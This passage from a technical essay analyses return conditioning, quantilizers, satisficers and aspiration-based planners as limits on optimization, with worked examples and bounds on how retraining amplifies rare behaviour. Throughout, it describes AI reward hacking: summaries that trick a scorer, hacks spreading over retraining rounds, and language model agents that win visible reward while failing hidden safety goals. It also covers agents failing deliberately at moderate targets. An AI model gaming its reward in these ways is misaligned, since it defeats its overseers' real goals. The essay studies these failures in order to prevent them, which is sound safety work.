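The excess disappears if the policy's label, z, carries no information about luck. If z is an environment-invariant statistic, and the test for invariance covers rewards as well as next states, then the environment's response doesn't change the probability of z. With z in place of "success" in the formula, every factor in brackets equals 1, and only 1/P(z) remains.

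The lemma of Yang and colleagues, that episodes labelled z in the data have the same distribution as those the policy produces under z, leads to the same conclusion:

expected cost under z ≤ (expected cost under the behaviour policy) / P(z).

For the delivery robot, the natural labels are "would take x if the road were blocked" and "would not". An episode on a clear road doesn't show which is true. If all clear-road episodes had the second label, the first would appear only when the road was blocked, so it would fail the test. The encoder therefore has to give the first label to a random 1% of clear-road episodes, the same share as on blocked roads. The road is then blocked half the time under both labels.

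| Label | Share of the data | Average return | Limit on the cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would take x | 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Would not take x | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0 |

A user who asks for an expected return of 1 still gets the first label and the same harm. But a return of 1 now has a share of 0.01 instead of 0.505, so the user can see before running the policy that the cost may rise a hundredfold, to 100 × 0.005 = 0.5. A target of 0.5 avoids the harm completely. A user who accepts at most ten times the behaviour policy's cost could refuse any label with a share below 0.1, which would rule out the target of 1 even if nobody knew about x.

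A quantilizer that chooses between these two plans before the robot sets out behaves similarly. With q = 0.1, it plans to take x with probability 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. Its success rate is 0.55 and its expected cost is 0.05, exactly ten times the behaviour policy's and therefore within the quantilizer's limit of 1/q. It stays within this limit because it ranks plans by expected utility, which already averages over the state of the road, whereas return conditioning selects episodes by their actual return, which depends partly on whether the road was clear.

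The repair is less direct for the continuous labels that Yang and colleagues use in practice. Their encoder outputs a Gaussian variable, so any exact value of z has probability zero and 1/P(z) is infinite. The limit must instead use the largest density of z for any single episode divided by its average density over the data. If the encoder gives each episode its own narrow range of z, this ratio is very large and the limit is of little use. Discrete clusters are easier to check because one can count the episodes in each.

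The policy also needs to receive the history. If it doesn't, the earlier guarantee for policies without memory preserves the limit only for damage that adds up step by step, where the damage at each step depends only on the current state and action. The guarantee doesn't cover damage caused by a combination of actions that are each harmless alone.

Quantilizers have a similar weakness when they make several decisions. If an agent samples from the top tenth of D separately at two steps, each unusual action becomes at most ten times as likely, but an unusual pair can become a hundred times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

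### What the limit assumes

The limit is a multiple of the behaviour policy's rate of harmful actions, so it is reassuring only if that rate is low, and users often can't tell how low it is. If a harmful action never occurs in 10,000 recorded episodes, its true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. With a label that covers 1% of the data, the limit is then 3%. Rates measured in the data also may not apply where the agent will run if the environment has changed or the recorded agents had information that the new one lacks.

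The limit also applies only to harm counted separately from hidden benefits. Suppose half of a person's ordinary actions have an unmeasured effect of −10 and half have one of +10, for an average of zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 could choose only from the harmful half. The average harm, counted alone, would rise from 5 to 10, as the limit allows, but the average net effect would fall from 0 to −10. Carey shows that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, a quantilizer has no guarantee on the net effect, and only plain imitation has one. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains don't, either imitation or straightforward optimization gives a better guarantee than anything in between.

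The assumption that the network learns accurately is hard to meet for rare actions. If the behaviour policy takes a disastrous action once in a million steps and the network learns a probability of one in a thousand, the learned policy is a thousand times as likely to take that action, even before any conditioning. Yet the error adds only about 0.001 per step to the training loss. According to Carey, errors arise in practice because the program has only a sample of the base distribution and imitates that sample imperfectly.

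In Carey's experiments, quantilizers imitated the human demonstrations that scored highest on a flawed measure of success. In all three tasks, they did better on the true objective than agents trained to maximize the flawed measure. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only on Hopper, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The pinball game had 380 demonstrations, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have about four to learn from.

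Retraining a policy on its own episodes weakens the protection, because each round limits the increase in expected harm only relative to the previous policy. If every round uses a label that covers 5% of the latest data, expected harm can rise to 20 times its original level in the first round and 400 times by the second. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* suggests always drawing a fixed share of the training data, such as half, from the original human demonstrations. This slows the growth but may not stop it. If half the data comes from those demonstrations and the label covers 5% of the mixture, expected harm could still grow tenfold each round.

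Finally, the 1/p limit grows as the target return becomes rarer in the data, and there is no limit for a return that no episode achieved. The network may then choose actions that the behaviour policy never took, and we can't tell from that policy's record how harmful those actions are.

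## Return conditioning as a way to limit optimization

Some researchers hope to use return conditioning to build agents that stop at a good-enough outcome. Like Taylor with the quantilizer, they worry that the behaviour with the highest reward may be one nobody wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces this to training on a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the real goal. Early in training, a high score usually reflects real quality, but stronger optimization favours outputs that raise the score without being good. In *Aspiration-based designs 1*, Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues (2024) suspect it may be impossible to write down any function that a very capable agent could safely maximize. They call the Decision Transformer the closest existing design to the non-maximizing agents they want.

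Suppose a language model writes 1,000 summaries and a program scores them. The program gives 500 good summaries a 5 and 490 bad ones a 0. The other 10 are useless but contain a phrase that makes the program give them a 10. The program scores 99% of the summaries correctly, yet choosing the summary with the highest score always gives a useless one.

### Three ways to command reward

In 2022, Sam Marks proposed an alternative in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*. A model first learns to imitate human episodes, and is then given a command for high reward and acts on it. It continues training on the episodes it produces, as the Online Decision Transformer does. Marks compares this to giving a generative model the caption "cat", which produces a normal picture of a cat. Adjusting an image to maximize a classifier's "cat" score instead produces a strange mixture of whiskers,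 ears and fur.

The post describes three ways to command reward.

1. Ask for a fixed return, such as 100, and keep it the same as the agent changes. This resembles a satisficer, an agent that aims for a good-enough outcome.
2. Ask for a percentile of earlier returns, such as the 95th, and update it as returns improve. This resembles a quantilizer, and is the version Marks prefers.
3. Sample from the model's usual behaviour, but multiply the probability of each episode by exp(reward). Marks trusts this version least because it is closest to maximizing.

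The table applies these commands to the 1,000 summaries, assuming that the model reproduces the selected examples exactly.

| Command | Good summaries | Summaries that trick the program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1% |
| A score of exactly 5 | 100% | 0% |
| The top 10% of scores | 90% | 10% |
| The top 1% of scores | 0% | 100% |
| Weight by exp(score/5) | 71% | 4% |
| Weight by exp(score) | 25% | 75% |
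| The highest score | 0% | 100% |

Mild selection improves the summaries and strong selection ruins them, whether the selection uses percentiles or exponential weights. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which exponential weighting lowers the share of acceptable outputs even though the reward looked predictive in training.

The fixed target does best here only because the trick scores above it. If the trick scored 5, about 2% of the summaries produced under that command would contain it. The user also has to know that good summaries score 5.

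### Why exponential weighting equals a KL penalty

A common way to restrain reinforcement learning is to penalize the agent for moving away from a baseline. Let P₀(τ) be the baseline probability of trajectory τ, R(τ) its return, and λ the strength of the penalty. Training then looks for the distribution P that maximizes

E_P[R] − λ · KL(P ‖ P₀).

The best choice is the baseline with exponential weights,

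P*(τ) = P₀(τ) · exp(R(τ)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove this, take logarithms and solve for the return:

R(τ) = λ log Z + λ log(P*(τ) / P₀(τ)).

Substituting this into the objective gives

E_P[R] − λ · KL(P ‖ P₀) = λ log Z − λ · KL(P ‖ P*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on P. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when P = P*, so P* is the unique maximizer. The third command is the case λ = 1. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement* (2025) uses the same result to steer text generation towards higher rewards without retraining the model.

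A Decision Transformer can sample from P* by drawing a return g with probability proportional to P₀(g) · exp(g), then acting with g as its target. This works only if the policy reproduces the recorded episodes that returned g, which it can't do when those returns depended partly on luck. Tomek Korbak raised a related objection to a step-by-step version of the method, arguing that the exponential weights favour lucky outcomes as well as good actions, so the agent acts as if the best possible next state will always follow.

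In the gambling task, weighting episodes by exp(reward) makes the policy take a₀, the worst gamble, 95% of the time and earn −4.75 on average. An agent that maximizes expected reward under a KL penalty on its actions alone would instead weight each action by the exponential of its *expected* reward, so it would take the sure payment 97% of the time and earn 0.88 on average. The two methods are equivalent for generating text, where nothing random follows the choice of a word, but they can behave very differently in a random environment.

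### The case for staying near human examples

Marks gives three reasons to expect safer behaviour from a model that imitates people. It learns from recordings, so it doesn't need to try dangerous actions to find out what they do. The recordings also reflect values that the reward leaves out, so if people never knocked over vases, the model is unlikely to knock them over even if the reward ignores vases. Finally, the model is less likely to invent new strategies, including deceptive ones.

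A model that only imitates people can't do much better than the best of them, so the proposal adds training on the agent's own episodes. Korbak notes that any improvement in this phase has to come from the real environment, because a model trained on episodes it imagined would not change on average. Marks hopes that new strategies will spread slowly enough for people to notice the bad ones and give negative feedback.

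How slowly harmful strategies spread depends on the command. Suppose a harmful strategy occurs in one episode in a million and earns a return 20 higher than any other strategy. Under exponential weighting with λ = 1, it would immediately account for at least 99.8% of the agent's behaviour. Under a command for the top 5%, it would occur in at most one episode in 50,000 after the first round, if luck doesn't affect returns.

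Marks describes these arguments as suggestive and lists several weaknesses.

- The model may behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. A commenter adds that if people always kept away from vases, a robot that drifts too close to one has no example of what to do next.
- A small change inside the model may cause a change in behaviour that people don't expect. A model that imitates people by planning three steps ahead might start planning four.
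- Harmful behaviour may differ only slightly from acceptable behaviour, so it could appear suddenly.
- The model may develop goals of its own while imitating people well.
- People must be able to demonstrate a safe way to do the task. This is plausible for tending a kitchen but less so for managing a power grid.

Safety also conflicts with progress, because the more accurately the model imitates people, the less it explores. The protection also weakens if other AI systems produced some of the data. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns of potentially fatal problems when a model predicts the output of another AI system without anyone realizing it.

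### Does the agent pursue the target or imitate past episodes?

One commenter on the post disputed that new strategies would spread slowly, arguing that a model that learns how its environment works might need to see a successful hack only once before using it all the time. Marks replied with an example in which the agent's memory holds 10,000 episodes, one of which contains a hack with a very high return. The top 5% is 500 episodes, so a policy that always hacked when asked for a top-5% return would predict the other 499 badly. Training should therefore make the hack only slightly more likely.

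The reader answered that one extreme return would change what the model counts as a top-5% return. If returns had been around 100, a single return of 10,000 would suggest that much higher returns were possible, and the agent would aim for those. Marks pointed out that the program calculates the percentile from stored episodes, so one new episode hardly changes it.

Marks traced the disagreement to two views of how the agent works. The reader thought that an agent with a target of R tries to make R likely, while Marks thought that it behaves as in past episodes that returned R. In the gambling task, an agent that tried to make a target of 1 likely would always take the sure payment. But the networks that Paster and colleagues trained came close to the lower return expected from imitation, which supports Marks's view.

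But a hack can spread quickly even under perfect imitation. Suppose that 10% of episodes begin with bad luck, after which ordinary play never reaches the top 5%, and that the single hack happened in one of these. Like the delivery robot on a blocked road, a perfect imitator would then hack after every bad start, because none of the 499 ordinary successes began that way. The next 10,000 episodes would contain about 1,000 hacks, enough to fill the entire top 5%. A real network would probably hack less often at first, since it also generalizes from similar situations.

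The reader also worried that a hack might give the agent enough control to produce any return it was asked for. Asking for a moderate return would then make the hack more likely, because it is reliable. Reliability has a limited effect in a single round of imitation, but repeated retraining on one fixed target gradually shifts the agent toward the most reliable strategy. Suppose a hack always produces the target, ordinary play does so 5% of the time by luck, and the agent chooses between them at the start. Each round multiplies the odds of the hack by 20. If the agent initially uses the hack in one episode in 10,000, it uses it in 44% of episodes after three rounds. An agent that imitates can therefore end up behaving like one that pursues its target after many rounds of retraining.

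### How far retraining can drift

If luck plays no part and each new policy trains only on the top 5% of the previous policy's episodes, then after three rounds an episode can be up to 20³ = 8,000 times as likely as it was in the original human data.

Keeping half the training data human, as Marks suggests, slows this growth. If the policy's ratio to the human data is d, the mixture's ratio is at most (1 + d)/2, and the next policy's ratio is at most 20 times that.

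| Round | Own episodes only | Policy, with half human data | Mixture for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 400 | 210 | 105.5 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 2,110 | about 1,056 |

These are upper limits, which a behaviour reaches only if it always earns a top-5% return. A behaviour that has no effect on the return doesn't become more common. A hack that starts in one episode in 10,000 could appear in at most 80% of episodes after three rounds without the human data, or 21% with it. People may therefore have only a few rounds to notice the hack, though each round replaces all of the agent's own data, which could take thousands of episodes.

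Adding human data keeps the ratio bounded over endless rounds only if its share is above 95%. With 99% human data, the ratio never exceeds 25, but the same limit applies to useful new strategies.

A fixed target drifts less when luck doesn't affect returns. If 5% of the human episodes earned exactly the target, the first round of conditioning can make an episode at most 20 times as likely as it was under the human policy. Every later episode also earns the target, so further rounds filter nothing out and the limit stays at 20. This is an argument against Marks's preference for percentile targets, since the return at a given percentile keeps rising as long as the agent improves. Repeated exponential weighting drifts towards maximizing reward, since three rounds have the same effect as weighting once by exp(3 × reward).

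### Planners that adjust their aspiration

Another approach is to calculate how to reach a moderate target instead of imitating episodes that reached it. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* (Dumas and Heitzig, 2023) aims for agents whose expected return equals a given value, the aspiration. It quotes Stuart Armstrong's objection that a self-improving satisficer, whose goal is at least a certain return, could easily get it by turning itself into a maximizer. An agent whose goal is exactly that return on average has less reason to do this.

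An agent can meet its target on average and still be unsafe. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer (2024), in *Aspiration-based designs 2*, give the example of an agent told to restore the pre-industrial global temperature. The agent could meet this target on average by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

Their planner uses less extreme actions. It uses a model of the environment to calculate the lowest and highest expected return still possible after each action. It then picks one action whose lowest expected return is at or below the aspiration and one whose highest is at or above it, and randomizes between them so that the average equals the aspiration. After the environment responds, the planner sets a new aspiration at the same relative position within the range that is now possible. For example, if the old aspiration was a quarter of the way from the lowest to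 the highest return for the chosen action, the new one is a quarter of the way up the range for the new state. On average, the reward received plus the new aspiration equals the old one. The planner therefore meets any feasible target on average, provided that its model is correct and the episode is finite.

Heitzig, Dima and Fischer illustrate this with a shopper who wants 2.5 apples on average. The market sells packs of three, and the shopper can buy one or two. The bus has a 2/3 chance of arriving before closing time, so the expected number of apples ranges from 2 to 4. The aspiration of 2.5 is a quarter of the way along this range. If the shopper arrives on time, the possible range is 3 to 6 and the new aspiration is 3.75, again a quarter of the way along, so the shopper buys the second pack a quarter of the time. If the bus is late, the new aspiration is 0. The average is 2/3 × 3.75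 = 2.5. Under the Decision Transformer's subtraction rule, the target would still be 2.5 on arrival. The closest choice would be one pack, for an average of 2.

Single episodes can still miss the target. If the planner can choose zero or one apple on each of two days and has an aspiration of one apple in total, it may toss a coin each day and end up with zero or two apples half the time.

Dumas and Heitzig tried to learn such behaviour without a model of the environment. Early results were promising on bandits but weak on more complex tasks. At first the agents underestimated future returns, so they chose high-reward actions and overshot the target. They then learned to avoid reward late in the episode, which brought the average down to the target. Rescaling the aspiration was less stable than subtracting rewards from it, because rescaling needs accurate estimates of both the lowest and highest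 achievable returns.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the planner to several quantities at once. A user could ask the delivery robot from the previous section to be on time for at least half its trips and to use the pavement on at most 1% of them. The method leaves the agent some freedom in choosing actions, which it can use to stay close to a default policy or to avoid situations where a fault could make events very unpredictable. The paper advises against maximizing any of these measures of safety, and suggests using them only to make some actions more likely than others.

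### Comparing the four designs

The satisficer in the table follows the standard definition in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018). It tries actions until it finds one whose average reward is above its aspiration, then keeps choosing that action.

| Design | What is bounded | What the user must trust | Response to bad luck | Can a moderate command mean deliberate failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
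| Conditioning on a fixed target | How much more common any episode becomes, if there is no luck | The recorded behaviour and the accuracy of the imitation | Asks for more from the remaining steps | Yes, if the recorded episodes with that return were failures |
| Quantilizer | Expected harm, as a multiple of the base distribution's | The base distribution | Ranks the actions available now | No, it samples from the best fraction |
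| Satisficer | Nothing about the actions it may choose | The reward and the order of the search | Keeps searching while below its aspiration | No, a higher return is also acceptable |
| Aspiration-based planner | The difference between the average return and the target | The model of the environment | Lowers its aspiration to what is still possible | Yes, it may give up reward to avoid overshooting |

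In a random environment, only the quantilizer's guarantee covers harms nobody thought of, though it weakens over many separate decisions. Dima and colleagues' method can limit a harm directly, but only if the user has named it and the model predicts it correctly.

The earlier three-step example shows the response to bad luck most clearly. A fault at the first step raises a return-conditioned policy's target from 10 to 16, twice the most that the last two steps can return. If faults are rare enough to ignore in the calculation, a planner that started with the bold action, normally worth 4, would aim for 6 from the last two steps whether or not the fault occurred, so it would not try to make up the loss.

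Satisficers may respond in the opposite way. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) notes that animals tend to prefer variable food sources when they expect to get too little food, and reliable ones when they expect enough. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024) presents an agent that adjusts how widely it explores based on how close it is to its aspiration. This may help it find a solution, but could be dangerous if some untried options are harmful.

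Deliberate failure is a particular problem for return conditioning. If experts usually earn 90, most recorded returns of 50 come from mistakes or bad luck. An agent with a target of 50 will repeat the mistakes, which could harm a patient or damage a machine. A planner can also fail on purpose. In the apple example, it could meet a target of 2.5 by walking to the market five times out of six and staying home the sixth time. Staying home is harmless, but the same strategy could do harm if it meant skipping every sixth dose of a medicine.

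### What experiments have tested

Marks proposed training the agent on safe human behaviour in small grid worlds, then measuring how quickly undesirable behaviour appears as it trains on its own episodes. In one of these worlds, an agent that should water tomatoes can instead put a bucket on its head so that every tomato looks watered. Marks also proposed testing whether the agent discovers a known scoring bug in the Atari game Qbert, and whether it overfits to a fixed reward model when it summarizes text. A commenter suggested adding exploits to the game NetHack. None of these experiments seems to have a published result.

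The study closest to testing Marks's claims is *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which turns safety grid worlds into text. Without training on the tasks, leading language models often earned a high visible reward while failing a hidden safety objective. Reinforcement learning on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters did not fix this, because the models settled on strategies that earned visible reward before they found the safe one. This suggests that starting from a competent model may not be enough. However, the study did not use return conditioning or safe human demonstrations of each task, so it doesn't test Marks's claims directly.

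Research on best-of-n sampling is more relevant to how strongly to select. In this method, a language model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Any answer becomes at most n times as likely as before, so n = 20 has the same limit as keeping the top 5%. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that as selection gets stronger, true quality typically rises and then falls. It proves that this must happen for a broad class of methods, including one that closely approximates exponential weighting. It also gives a way to find the best selection strength. Limiting the density ratio therefore doesn't ensure good results by itself, because the best limit depends on how the proxy fails.

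*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that best-of-n is vulnerable when the reward model is accurate only for typical answers, and proposes lowering the scores of unusual answers. This fits Marks's argument for staying near the training data, but the method still picks the answer with the highest adjusted score.

Repeated selection also carries the risk that scores keep rising while true quality falls. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a study in which this could happen when one model repeatedly judged another's output.

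These studies all select or train for high scores. A direct test would involve training a language model on answers labelled with their scores, asking it for both moderate and high scores, and having people judge the results. Testing the claim about slow drift would also require retraining the model on its own answers for several rounds and counting how often each new exploit appeared.
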